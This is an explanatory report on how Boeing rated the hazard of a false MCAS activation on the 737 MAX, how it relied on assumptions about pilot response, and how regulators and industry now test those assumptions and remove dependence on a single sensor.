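Boeing first assessed MCAS in late 2012, when the system could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. It rated unwanted movement up to that limit "major", and gave the same rating to unwanted movement equivalent to a three-second runaway. KNKT also reports that Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation "hazardous" in the wider operational envelope, which includes maneuvers that are rare in airline service. The "major" rating applied to normal flight and determined how much further analysis Boeing had to do.

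| Rating | Customary limit per flight hour | Failure modes analysis and fault tree | Usual consequence for sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | Not generally required | One can be enough |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | Required | Generally two |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | Required | At least two, since no single failure may cause the outcome |

Boeing could have designed MCAS to compare two AOA sensors, but the "major" rating did not require it. The assumption that pilots would respond correctly therefore influenced how many sensors MCAS used. If Boeing had assumed that some crews would lose control, it would have had to rate the failure as more severe and change the design.

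The rating also made the error harder to discover. KNKT points out that a failure modes and effects analysis could have shown that one faulty sensor was enough to set off MCAS, which could have challenged the rating. Boeing did not have to perform this analysis because it had already rated the failure "major", and the analysis was mandatory only for failures with a more severe rating.

Boeing did analyze faulty AOA readings in its separate assessment of the air data system, which supplies airspeed and altitude. It considered the loss of one AOA sensor followed by a false reading from the other. It judged the effect hazardous until the crew recognized the problem, and calculated that two independent failures were extremely unlikely to coincide. But a single false reading could activate MCAS. KNKT argues that Boeing should have assessed MCAS together with the other effects of a faulty AOA sensor.

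After the crashes, regulators demanded the more detailed analysis. A board of experts who had not worked on the original certification reviewed the redesigned MCAS. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), the board's action items included a requirement that Boeing submit the final MCAS fault trees. Boeing also had to explain how its hazard assessments for the whole aircraft and for individual systems fitted together, and how its analysis of single and multiple failures verified those assessments.

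### The March 2016 extension to low speed

Flight tests showed that the MAX needed more help from MCAS near a stall at low speed, so in March 2016 Boeing raised the limit on MCAS's stabilizer movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The limit at high Mach numbers stayed almost unchanged. The stabilizer has to move farther at low speed because slower air exerts less force on it.

According to KNKT, the stabilizer can move at most 4.2 degrees nose-down. Two full activations would therefore move it that far if the pilots did not reverse them, whereas at the original limit on each activation it would have taken seven.

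Boeing reviewed the hazard ratings after this change, although it did not update every safety document. Its engineers reasoned that unwanted MCAS activation was most dangerous at high speed, where the limit had hardly changed. They had rated the failure "major" there, and Boeing kept that rating because the worst case determines the rating for all of normal flight. It also decided not to simulate a three-second runaway at low speed, since three seconds of movement would not reach the new limit and so had to be less severe than a full activation.

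The evidence conflicts on whether pilots ever tested the full low-speed movement of 2.5 degrees. KNKT writes in one passage of its report that Boeing evaluated this movement in a simulator and rated it "minor", but in another that the simulations covered only the high-speed limit of 0.6 degrees. The NTSB reports that pilots re-evaluated the hazards in the motion simulator after the change, but does not specify how far the stabilizer moved.

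### Why repeated activation escaped the rating

Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly by mistake. They concluded that this would be no worse than a single activation, because they assumed the flight crew would trim out each one.

This conclusion follows only if the pilots reverse each movement completely. Otherwise the unreversed parts add up, as in the earlier example of a pilot who stops every command after four seconds.

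A pilot who reverses 90 percent of each full activation is still 2.5 degrees out of trim after ten activations, the same as if one had gone uncorrected. Boeing concluded that pilots could control the aircraft with the column alone, which was true for one activation but not for the accumulated movement.

Boeing was counting on pilots to use the trim switches, but these also reset MCAS, which allowed the failure to repeat. A pilot who only pulled on the column would have faced a single activation. KNKT lists three ways to recover: stop using the trim switches, trim long enough to remove the whole force, or cut off electric trim. Short trim inputs were dangerous, but pilots who did not know about MCAS had no obvious reason to avoid them.

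In its later review of the redesigned aircraft, the FAA (2022) listed the single AOA sensor, the repeated commands after a reset and the size of the stabilizer movement as three separate safety issues. A second sensor would make false activations rarer, but if one occurred, pilots would still face repeated commands.

### Boeing's defense of the method

Boeing had followed FAA guidance. The assumption that pilots would retrim immediately came from the agency's flight-test guide. Federal rules also let a manufacturer rely on pilots to override a failed automatic system with the normal controls, as long as this does not take exceptional skill or strength. KNKT describes the assumptions as industry standards that both Boeing and the FAA used.

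The Special Committee (2020), a panel the US transportation secretary appointed to review aircraft certification, reports that the FAA found Boeing had shown compliance using accepted methods. The assessment rated unwanted MCAS activation as less hazardous than a runaway stabilizer, which pilots already had to train for. This comparison was reasonable for a single activation, because MCAS could move the stabilizer only a limited distance at a time. The report is weaker evidence that the assumptions were sound, because the panel's instructions excluded a technical evaluation of them.

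The aviation blog Satcom Guru acknowledges in *flawed assumptions pave path to disaster* (2019) that Boeing's assumption about stopping stabilizer failures had worked for 60 years, starting with the 707. But on those aircraft, pulling back on the column was enough to stop a nose-down runaway, and Boeing disabled that safeguard for MCAS. Satcom Guru argues that this change alone should have raised the rating to "hazardous". The argument is persuasive because pilots' first response is to pull back, and both Lion Air crews did so within three seconds.

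The NTSB explains that the FAA's 1988 circular on system safety lets manufacturers assume a correct response from pilots partly because they must show that the controls and warnings minimize crew errors. The regulation also requires them to consider the warning cues available to the crew. Boeing assessed the stabilizer movement without the other alerts that a faulty AOA sensor would cause, so it did not establish how easily pilots could recognize this failure. The NTSB faults the FAA's guidance, too, for not giving manufacturers clear direction on how to account for several alerts at once.

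Boeing therefore has a good case that it did not invent a lenient method for MCAS, but a weaker case for the "major" rating. The federal rule on overriding failures concerns "initial counteraction", and the crews did counter the first MCAS activation. To rate the whole failure "major", Boeing also had to assume that pilots would keep countering it successfully.

### Multiplying the failure rate by the crew's error rate

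Suppose a sensor fault triggers a dangerous automatic movement once in 100,000 flight hours, and one crew in 100 fails to recover. The probability of a crash from this cause is then 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, or 1 in 10 million. That is 100 times the customary limit for a catastrophic failure, which is 1 in 1 billion. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft described earlier, which flies three million hours a year, would average about one such crash every three years.

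The table keeps the illustrative sensor fault rate of 1 in 100,000 flight hours and varies the crews' performance.

| Crews that fail to recover | Crashes per flight hour | Compared with the catastrophic limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 times too frequent |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million | 100 times too frequent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million | 10 times too frequent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion | At the limit |

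No practical test could confirm the performance in the last row, because a manufacturer would need almost 30,000 crews, by the same calculation that gave 299 for a rate of 1 in 100.

Actual AOA faults were rarer than in this example. KNKT reports 25 stick shaker activations, mostly due to AOA failures, in more than 240 million flight hours on 737s over 17 years. That is roughly one in 10 million hours, far below the maximum rate allowed for a "major" failure. At that rate, if 99 in 100 crews had recovered from a false MCAS activation, the risk of a crash would have been close to the limit for a catastrophic failure.

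The accident investigations identified three crews that faced a false MCAS activation, and two of them lost control. Three flights are too few to calculate a reliable error rate, but if only 1 crew in 100 failed, the chance of at least two failures in three flights would be about 1 in 3,400.

Manufacturers do not normally make this calculation. KNKT notes that safety assessments leave human error out of the probabilities even when they rely on the crew to prevent an accident. In effect, this sets the crew's error rate to zero. One reason is that reliable figures are hard to obtain. The NTSB cites a 2002 study by the FAA and industry that found no method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

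Under a separate rule, no single failure may be catastrophic, regardless of its estimated probability. The fail-safe principle in the FAA's 1988 circular requires designers to assume that any one component can fail during a flight. The rule guards against faults that a failure rate may not capture. For example, the sensor on Lion Air flight 610 had most likely left a repair shop with the wrong calibration.

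Whether this rule forbids a design can also depend on how pilots are assumed to respond. If the crew can be relied on to recover from a false AOA reading, the failure is not catastrophic and a single sensor is acceptable. Otherwise, one faulty sensor can cause a crash, and the rule forbids the design however rarely the sensor fails.

### Lauda Air flight 004

On 26 May 1991, a Boeing 767 operated by Lauda Air was climbing out of Bangkok when the thrust reverser on its left engine deployed. A thrust reverser redirects engine thrust forward to slow the aircraft after landing. The aircraft rolled, dived and broke up, killing all 223 people on board. Thailand's Aircraft Accident Investigation Committee published its findings in 1993.

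Before the accident, Boeing and the FAA had considered the 767 controllable with a reverser deployed in flight. The supporting flight test took place at low speed with the engine at idle. The Lauda Air aircraft was flying at 78 percent of the speed of sound with its engines at climb power. At that speed, the disturbed air from the reverser reduced the aircraft's lift by about a quarter.

Investigators used a simulator to find out how long the pilots had to respond. Boeing's chief 767 test pilot could recover only by applying full opposite rudder and control wheel within about four seconds if the right engine stayed at high power, or within about six if he reduced it to idle at the start of the recovery. The committee concluded that a crew who did not expect the failure could not have controlled it.

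A pilot who met the usual four-second assumption would have started to recover just as the shorter limit expired, and might still have been too late. The MAX crews had minutes, but they had to work out which of several actions would stop the failure from returning. In both cases, Boeing had judged the failure controllable based on milder conditions than the crews faced.

After the Lauda Air accident, manufacturers added locks to prevent thrust reversers from deploying in flight. The safety argument then depended on making deployment much less likely rather than on pilots controlling the aircraft after a reverser deployed.

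### The 2024 safety-assessment rule

The FAA revised its 1970 criteria for system safety in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule that took effect on 26 September 2024. Most of the preparation predated the MAX accidents. In 2006 the FAA had asked an advisory committee for consistent criteria, and the committee's working group finished in May 2010. The European regulator adopted the group's recommendations in January 2020.

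The rule mainly concerns latent failures, which are hidden from the crew when they occur. Previously, a manufacturer could certify an aircraft in which a latent failure and one other failure would together cause a catastrophe. Manufacturers must now limit the likelihood of such combinations if either failure could stay hidden for more than one flight. They must also include the maintenance tasks identified by their safety assessments in the aircraft's mandatory maintenance instructions. The ban on catastrophic single failures, previously based on FAA guidance, is now in the general safety regulation.

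The rule also applies more consistent criteria to different systems. The FAA explains that modern systems are so closely connected that separate sets of requirements could leave a hazard uncovered. For thrust reversers, manufacturers may now choose to meet the general safety criteria, which limit how likely a dangerous failure may be.

A new circular, AC 25.1309-1B, accompanies the rule and replaces the one from 1988. It includes guidance on how to identify and justify the assumptions, data and analytical methods in a safety assessment. In 2014, the NTSB had asked for such guidance, along with an appropriate margin of caution, for designs that use new technology.

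This guidance is the change most relevant to MCAS, because a manufacturer that has to justify its assumptions must explain why it expects pilots to trim immediately and completely. The limits on latent failures would not have affected the original design, because a single false reading was enough to trigger MCAS. The ban on catastrophic single failures would not have applied either, as long as Boeing rated the failure "major". The main changes the FAA lists do not include a pilot response time or a limit on crew errors.

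The European regulator addressed the pilot's role more directly in a 2022 certification memorandum on human factors in functional hazard assessments. GAMA lists the memorandum among the guidance on crew assumptions.

The US rule applies to manufacturers seeking type certification and does not require them to reassess every aircraft already in service. In 2019, the NTSB had recommended a broader review of US-certified airliners. Where a manufacturer had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly to an uncommanded flight control input, it would have to consider every alert the crew might face and improve the design, procedures or training where necessary.

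## Testing the assumption with pilots

A manufacturer can check its assumptions about pilots by simulating the failure and watching how they respond. Boeing did this while developing MCAS, but it simulated only part of the failure and kept its assumption even after one of its test pilots responded too slowly.

### What Boeing simulated

Boeing tested unwanted MCAS activation in an engineering simulator by moving the stabilizer at the same speed and for the same length of time as MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column become heavier and noticed the nose dropping. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to evaluate how pilots responded to the movement, whatever its cause. It therefore did not simulate a false AOA reading, and the pilots received none of the warnings that such a reading sets off.

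| Cue | Boeing's simulator test | The three flights with a false AOA reading |
|---|---|---|
| Trim wheel turning | Yes | Yes |
| Heavier control column | Yes | Yes |
| Nose dropping | Yes | Yes |
| Stick shaker | No | Yes |
| Airspeed and altitude disagreement alerts | No | Yes |

The crews on those flights were also already dealing with the false warnings when the stabilizer began to move.

An advantage of Boeing's method is that one test of a runaway stabilizer's movement can represent all the possible causes, provided that the cause has no other effects in the cockpit. A faulty AOA sensor has many other effects there, so the test does not fully represent that failure.

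After the Lion Air crash, Boeing reviewed its own work and presented the results to the FAA in December 2018. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing had identified false data from a single AOA sensor as a possible failure but, on the basis of "engineering judgment", had not analyzed it. It also had not simulated the loss of one AOA sensor followed by a false reading from the other. Boeing concluded that none of this had broken the FAA's rules.

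The FAA requires that pilots be able to detect and understand cockpit alerts in all foreseeable conditions, including when several alerts appear together. Boeing's simulator test could not show whether pilots would recognize a runaway stabilizer in those conditions.

### A response of more than ten seconds

On 1 November 2012, a Boeing engineer wrote to colleagues about recent simulator sessions in which the stabilizer ran away during a wind-up turn, a steadily tightening turn used in flight tests. One pilot, helped by good teamwork, recognized the problem and reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds to use the cut-out switch, with less teamwork in trimming the nose back up by hand, and found the condition "catastrophic".

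The engineer asked whether pilots trained on MCAS would respond quickly enough to justify rating the failure "hazardous", or whether it should be rated "catastrophic" on the assumption that "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough". A catastrophic rating would have ruled out a single sensor, so the single-sensor design depended on the assumption that pilots would respond quickly enough.

Boeing recorded the result, in nearly the same words each time, in six internal coordination sheets on the requirements for MCAS, dated from July 2015 to June 2018. According to the sheets, a typical reaction took about four seconds, and the failure was hazardous if pilots were trained to recognize the runaway and worked as a team. If the reaction took more than ten seconds, the failure was catastrophic because the pilots could not stop the aircraft from exceeding its speed limit. Boeing has found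 no record that it shared any of these sheets with the FAA.

The test was probably harsher than anything MCAS could have done in 2012. The sheets describe "stabilizer runaways to pilot reaction", which suggests that the stabilizer kept moving until the pilot stopped it. At the MCAS rate, it would have moved 2.7 degrees in ten seconds, whereas the original MCAS stopped at 0.6 degrees. Boeing had also run the test only in wind-up turns. These belong to the wider operational envelope, where Boeing already rated unwanted MCAS activation "hazardous", so the result did not directly contradict the "major" rating for normal flight.

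This defense weakened in March 2016, when Boeing raised the MCAS limit to 2.5 degrees at low Mach numbers. A single activation could then move the stabilizer almost as far as a ten-second runaway, although at speeds where the movement has less effect. Repeated activations could move it as far as the runaway at any speed. Boeing issued one of the six sheets on 30 March 2016 and three more after that, all with essentially the same passage about the 2012 result.

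Two former leaders of the MAX program told House investigators in 2020 that they had not known about the result. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, said he learned of it while preparing for his interview. He added that he had "always known" a runaway stabilizer would be catastrophic if the pilots did not intervene. Keith Leverkuhn, the program's general manager, said he understood in general that some malfunctions can be catastrophic if the crew does not react in time.

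The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure objected that Teal's answer missed the point, because a trained test pilot had tried to intervene but was too late. The objection is sound. Teal addressed how bad the outcome is when pilots fail to respond, but the 2012 session was evidence about how often they might fail.

Testing two pilots gave only a little information, because two are too few to establish how often pilots respond that slowly. But if only 1 pilot in 100 were that slow, the chance of finding at least one among two would be about 2 percent. The result was unlikely enough under Boeing's assumption to justify testing more pilots.

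### Deciding which assumptions to test

An airliner's safety assessments contain many assumptions about pilots, and no manufacturer can test them all with airline crews. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed a method for deciding which assumptions need the most evidence, in a draft memorandum reported by the aviation news service FlightGlobal. The memorandum covers failures whose severity rating depends on what the crew does. EASA wrote that most manufacturers "do not conduct any systematic and structured activity" to show that their assumptions are valid, and it asked for a documented process with traceable evidence.

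The memorandum sets criteria for how closely to examine each assumption and gives guidance on acceptable methods, according to a summary by the website ifairworthy. It also covers the mental steps in recognizing and diagnosing a failure, which EASA thought existing guidance lacked. EASA's *Certification Memoranda Overview* (2024) lists the second issue of a memorandum on this subject as published on 10 May 2023.

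GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) describes another way to choose. Specialists in human factors, flight operations, system design and safety break the crew's work into tasks and list the errors that pilots could reasonably be expected to make in each one, such as acting too late, doing too little or using the wrong control. They then rate the severity of each error twice, first assuming that nothing prevents or corrects it and then with the design's protections in place.

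The difference between the two ratings shows how much the protections reduce the severity of an error. If an error would be catastrophic without them and only major with them, the manufacturer needs strong evidence that they work. GAMA allows a lower severity rating for three kinds of protection: those that block the error, those that help the crew notice and undo it, and those that help the crew cope with its effects. A guard over a switch does not lower the rating, because it makes an error less likely without reducing the severity of its consequences.

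For MCAS, the obvious errors to examine would have been trimming too little and trimming too late. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column protected against both errors, but it did not stop MCAS. That left the cut-out switches, which help only after the crew has diagnosed the problem. The analysis would have shown that this diagnosis was the step to test.

GAMA's method has gaps that matter for a failure like this one. It recommends assessing one error at a time, and a single short trim input looks harmless. The underlying regulation also excludes errors in manual flying skill, and a manufacturer might argue that trimming too little is such an error. For errors in normal conditions, GAMA recommends accepting a severity of "major" or lower. It sets no acceptable level for errors made while responding to a failure, as the MAX crews were doing, because the failure already has a severity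 of its own.

Analysis and simulator tests make up for each other's weaknesses. Some errors are too rare to appear in a test, and provoking one may require hints that change how the pilots behave. But the specialists doing the analysis may not think of an error that a real crew makes in the first few minutes of a test.

### Choosing and preparing the pilots

Airline pilots are the closest match to the people who will fly the aircraft, according to GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025), voluntary guidance for manufacturers. Test pilots know more about aircraft behavior and are practiced at finding design problems. GAMA advises against using development test pilots as participants if they worked on the design or helped write the test. Where airline pilots are unavailable, other company pilots with airline experience may take their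 place, usually with the regulator's approval.

The group should include both pilots with roughly the minimum flight hours needed to operate the type and pilots with more than 3,000 hours. GAMA also recommends mixing captains and first officers and, where practicable, recruiting from at least two or three regions, cultures or language backgrounds. The two members of a crew should come from the same airline, so that differences between airlines' procedures do not affect the result.

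Testing with airline pilots has drawbacks besides expense and scheduling. Repeated emergencies in the simulator can tire them or damage their confidence. They may also learn a response there that would be wrong on the aircraft they fly at work.

The pilots must know the aircraft well enough that a lack of training cannot explain their mistakes, but the training should not reveal the failure. GAMA warns that a briefing that focuses on one alert can lead crews to expect it. A manufacturer can reduce this effect by including normal flights and unrelated failures in the session. But a particular failure can surprise each crew only once, so a second attempt does not measure how the crew responds to an unexpected failure.

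To test MCAS with pilots, Boeing would have had to decide whether to tell the participants that the system existed. A test should give crews the same information airline pilots will receive. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so a representative test would have used pilots who had never heard of it. In the 2012 question, however, the engineer assumed that pilots would know about the system.

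### Reproducing the alerts and the workload

The most reliable way to produce the right alerts is to introduce the fault at its source. If engineers feed a false AOA reading into the simulator's computers from takeoff, the stick shaker starts, the airspeed and altitude readings disagree, and MCAS activates after the flaps retract. The engineers do not have to guess which warnings the crew would get. This requires a simulator that reproduces the connections between the aircraft's systems, and such a simulator may not exist early in a program.

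Alerts can divide the crew's attention, and some lead to the wrong checklist. The NTSB compares the MAX accidents with the crash of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that fell into the Atlantic in 2009 after its airspeed probes became blocked. French investigators concluded that the series of failure messages did not help the crew diagnose the problem quickly or match them to the right procedure. In 1996, an FAA team warned that the many secondary alerts after a major failure could make the primary one hard to find.

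A realistic test should also require the pilots to talk to air traffic control, read checklists and share tasks, as the Lion Air crew did. GAMA accepts that a manufacturer may sometimes replace one pilot with a "confederate", who knows the purpose of the test and follows a script. This gives the engineers more control when they mainly want to study the other pilot's actions. Using a confederate would have been a poor choice for MCAS, because the two pilots in 2012 differed partly in their teamwork.

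### Defining success

The engineers should decide what counts as success before the first session. Otherwise, they may be tempted to dismiss a slow or confused response as an unusual case.

Boeing concluded that pilots could return the aircraft to level flight with the column or with trim. That is one possible standard for a pilot test, and the captain of Lion Air 610 met it repeatedly. If his flight had been a simulator session that ended after the first few MCAS activations, Boeing could have recorded it as a success.

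A better standard for a repeating failure would require the crew to bring the aircraft back into trim and stop the failure from recurring. The aircraft would also have to stay within its speed limits, with column forces the pilots could hold for as long as necessary. The session would have to last long enough for small errors to accumulate and for the pilots to hand over control if they wished.

Engineers can run the failure with different response delays to find the latest moment at which recovery is still possible, then compare this limit with crews' actual response times. Indonesian investigators did something similar after the accident. According to a news report quoted by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, they found in a MAX simulator that the column became too heavy to move after two uncorrected MCAS activations.

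It is worth recording separately when the crew first appears to notice something, makes the first trim input, chooses a checklist and uses the cut-out switches. If crews fail, these times show whether they noticed the problem late, misunderstood it or could not carry out the right procedure. Each of these failures would call for a different change to the aircraft or the training.

### How many crews

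Even if every crew in a test succeeds, some crews in the airlines might still fail. For n crews, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate p follows from the same calculation as for late responses:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three.

| Crews tested, all successful | Upper bound on the failure rate | Rule of three |
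|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 7 | 35% | 43% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

If seven out of seven crews succeed in a test, the failure rate among all crews could still be about one third. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 percent takes about 300 crews if none fails, or about 473 if one does.

GAMA recommends three to five crews for certification tests, in line with EASA's guidance, and these can include crews from the regulator. It suggests more than three for features that are especially new, complex or closely connected with other systems. Even if all five crews succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 45 percent.

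Such small tests can still reveal common problems, and so show that an assumption is badly wrong. If 30 percent of crews would fail, a test of five crews has an 83 percent chance of including at least one that fails. The chance drops to 41 percent if 10 percent of crews would fail, and to 5 percent if only 1 percent would, so a small test cannot show that failures are rare.

The same formula applies to response times. After testing three crews, a manufacturer can be 95 percent confident only that at least 37 percent of all crews would respond within the slowest measured time. It would need to test 59 crews to have the same confidence about 95 percent of all crews. A manufacturer that bases its assumed response time on the slowest of a few crews should add a large margin.

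These calculations assume that the manufacturer chooses crews at random and tests each one once. GAMA's advice to include pilots from both ends of the experience range makes a small test better at finding problems, but the share of crews that fail is then no longer a fair estimate for the airlines as a whole. Running ten sessions with each of 30 crews is also not equivalent to testing 300 crews, because a crew's first session changes how it responds in later ones.

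Testing 300 crews for every important failure would be impractical, and even then the failure rate could still be 1 percent. For a failure that could destroy the aircraft, a manufacturer gains more by making the crew's task easier than by testing more crews. If the slowest of ten crews takes 12 seconds, the test is reasonably reassuring when the aircraft stays controllable for two minutes, but provides very little reassurance when it stays controllable for only 13 seconds.

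### Using the results

A test improves safety only if someone can change the design when pilots do badly. Boeing had a chance to change MCAS in June 2016, a few months after extending it to low speeds. During a low-speed test flight on 13 June, a pilot noticed that MCAS was working against his trim inputs. An engineer saw in the flight data that the aircraft was oscillating and recommended entering the problem in Boeing's tracking system, and one of the test pilots did so.

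One engineer then asked what would happen if the AOA reading was faulty, and a colleague replied, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another engineer did not consider the issue a safety matter, but added that a pilot who kept countering MCAS could gradually end up far out of trim. This is close to what happened on Lion Air flight 610.

At a meeting on 22 June, participants decided to raise the angle at which MCAS activated so that it would no longer interfere with that maneuver. They also discussed a false high AOA reading. According to minutes obtained by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, they reasoned that other systems, such as the stick shaker, would also react and that the effect of MCAS was small in comparison. They saw no need for a redesign or further flight tests.

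The engineers at the meeting treated the other warnings as a reason to worry less about MCAS. They could have tested that view in a simulator, using a false AOA reading to see whether pilots found the stabilizer movement harder to recognize when the stick shaker was running. They had identified both the fault and how it could become dangerous, but they settled the question by discussion.

When a crew fails a test, the manufacturer can change the automation, the alerts, the procedure or the training, and must then test the change with new crews. Changes to the automation are usually the most dependable because they do not rely on pilots' memory, but they become expensive late in a program. GAMA therefore recommends bringing in representative pilots during development, when manufacturers can still change the design in response to their mistakes. In its guidance on error analysis, GAMA also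 asks manufacturers to include errors seen in tests or in service. A lack of airline reports does not prove that an error cannot happen, since crews may not have reported it.

Airline operations eventually provide far more evidence than any simulator program. EASA's *Final Certification Memorandum CM-21.A-A-003*, published in August 2024, gives manufacturers guidance on analyzing reports of events in which human actions led, or could lead, to an unsafe condition.

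Before the MAX returned to service, airline crews also helped evaluate the new pilot training. In September 2020, regulators from the United States, Europe, Canada and Brazil met at London Gatwick Airport to decide what training to require. Crews with different levels of experience tried the training Boeing had proposed. Crews who have just practiced a failure are prepared for it, so such sessions are weak evidence of how quickly a crew would recognize the same failure if it happened unexpectedly months later.

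### The NTSB's recommendations

In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA based on the MAX accidents. They cover the aircraft already in service, the methods for testing assumptions and the design of cockpit alerts.

| Number | What the NTSB asked the FAA to do |
|---|---|
| A-19-10 | Require Boeing to review the MAX safety assessments that assumed immediate, correct responses to unwanted flight control inputs, taking into account every alert the crew might face, and to improve the design, procedures or training where needed |
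| A-19-11 | Require the same for all other airliners with US type certificates |
| A-19-12 | Inform other countries' regulators about A-19-11 and encourage them to consider it |
| A-19-13 | Develop reliable methods for checking assumptions about how pilots recognize and respond to failures |
| A-19-14 | Write those methods into the regulations and guidance, and re-examine the assumptions that the guidance allows |
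| A-19-15 | Develop design standards for systems that help pilots see which failure matters most |
| A-19-16 | Require such systems on airliners |

A-19-14 depends on A-19-13, and A-19-16 depends on A-19-15. The FAA cannot require manufacturers to use a method of testing assumptions until it has one. The NTSB thought better methods probably existed already, because researchers had published many studies of human performance since the FAA issued its safety circular in 1988. It was concerned that certification did not require manufacturers to use these methods.

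Much of the later guidance on the subject of A-19-13 has come from industry. GAMA's two reports are voluntary and grew out of its 2023 review of the MAX recommendations. In the December 2025 report, the later of the two, GAMA wrote that existing guidance called for representative pilots but gave no detailed criteria for selecting them. As of April 2026, the FAA had still not issued regulations for the legal requirement to use realistic response times.

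A working group at EUROCAE, the European organization that writes technical standards for aviation equipment, has drafted a document on human considerations in functional hazard assessments. The group, WG-63 SG-2, is led by an Airbus specialist and set a target publication date of 30 June 2026.

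## Finding and removing dependence on a single sensor

A manufacturer can prevent a false command instead of relying on pilots to recover from it. It first has to find every place where one wrong reading is enough to cause such a command. Counting an aircraft's sensors is not enough. The MAX, for example, had two AOA vanes, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight.

### Tracing a command back to its inputs

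Engineers can find a dependence on a single sensor by starting at the part that moves and tracing its commands backward. On the original MAX, the motor that moved the stabilizer took MCAS commands from a flight control computer. That computer checked the autopilot, the flaps, the Mach number and the angle of attack, which it read from a single vane. The chain included no second measurement of the angle, so the system could not check a wrong reading against another one.

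The autopilot and flap conditions offered little protection, because pilots routinely meet both when they fly by hand after takeoff. The Mach number affected only the threshold and the size of the movement. The vane was therefore the only input that could trigger MCAS by itself.

Engineers then ask what would happen if each input went wrong in different ways. A sensor can stop sending data, stick at one value, drift, read too high by a constant amount or produce brief spikes. A complete loss of data is usually the easiest fault for a computer to detect. On the Lion Air aircraft, the computers rejected the old sensor's faulty signal but accepted the steady but wrong signal from its replacement.

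Engineers also need to trace each sensor forward to everything that uses it. Tracing back from the stabilizer would have led them to the vane, but not to the false stall warning and conflicting airspeeds that the same vane could cause. The method applies to any automatic function. On Turkish Airlines flight 1951, for example, one faulty radio altimeter led the autothrottle to reduce thrust on approach.

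### Four ways to use sensors

A function that uses one sensor is the cheapest to build and the simplest to analyze, but it acts on every reading the software can't recognize as implausible.

With two sensors, a computer can compare the readings and shut the function down if they differ too much. The comparison alone does not show which sensor is wrong, so the crew loses the function when either one fails. Two sensors are therefore enough only if the aircraft can fly safely without the function. Losing MCAS, for example, makes the MAX's control column lighter than intended at high angles of attack, which matters only if the aircraft gets that close to a stall.

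Engineers must also choose how large a difference to tolerate. Vanes on opposite sides of the nose give different readings when the aircraft flies slightly sideways, so a small threshold would shut the function down in normal flight, while a large one would leave moderate errors undetected.

With three sensors, the function can continue after one fails. Computers often use the median, the middle of the three values. If the sensors read 2, 3 and 50 degrees, the median is 3 degrees, while the average is more than 18. The manufacturer pays for a third vane with its own heating, wiring and data processing. The manufacturer also needs software that decides when to reject a sensor and how to continue with the other two. If two sensors fail in the same way, that software may reject the correct one.

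The fourth design replaces the extra vane with an estimate computed from other data. In steady, straight flight through still air, the angle of attack roughly equals the nose's angle above the horizon minus the climb angle. If the nose is 5 degrees up and the aircraft is climbing at 2 degrees, the angle of attack is about 3 degrees, and a vane that reads 24 must be wrong. Wind and abrupt maneuvers make the estimate less accurate. An estimate that uses airspeed or altitude could also contain the error of the vane it is supposed to check, because the MAX uses its vanes to correct both values.

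The table compares the designs using illustrative rates. Each sensor gives a false reading once per 100,000 flight hours, the sensors fail independently, and no fault lasts longer than an hour.

| Design | False command, per flight hour | When one sensor fails | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 100,000 | The function may act wrongly | Depends on the crew to correct it |
| Two, compared | 1 in 10 billion | The crew loses the function, about once in 50,000 hours | More wiring, more shutdowns |
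| Three, voting | About 1 in 3 billion | The function continues | A third vane, more complex software |
| Two and an estimate | Depends on the estimate | The function can continue if the estimate shows which vane is wrong | More software and testing, lower accuracy in maneuvers |

Three sensors produce false commands slightly more often than two, because any of the three possible pairs could outvote the remaining sensor. The main benefit of the third sensor is that the crew keeps the function after one failure.

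### When sensors fail together

The rates in the table assume that the sensors fail independently. If each fails once in 100,000 hours, the probability that two independent sensors both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 10 billion.

Now suppose that 1 percent of sensor failures have a cause that disables both sensors, such as icing. These common-cause failures happen at a rate of 0.01 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷ per hour, or once every 10 million hours. That is a thousand times the rate at which both sensors would fail independently. In a fleet that flies three million hours a year, both sensors would fail together about once every three years instead of once every 3,300 years.

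| Share of failures with a common cause (illustrative) | Both sensors fail, per flight hour |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.01% | About 1 in 900 million |
| 0.1% | About 1 in 100 million |
| 1% | About 1 in 10 million |
| 10% | About 1 in 1 million |

Even if only one failure in 10,000 has a common cause, the rate of these common-cause failures slightly exceeds the customary limit for a catastrophic failure. Engineers can seldom measure such a small share, so a calculation for two or three sensors may depend mostly on how independent they assume the sensors are. Adding another identical vane does not help if the same ice can block it.

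Hidden failures have a similar effect. If a fault in either sensor could go unnoticed for 1,000 hours, the other would have much longer to fail too. The average rate at which both fail would then rise to about 1 in 10 million per hour, even if the failures had no common cause.

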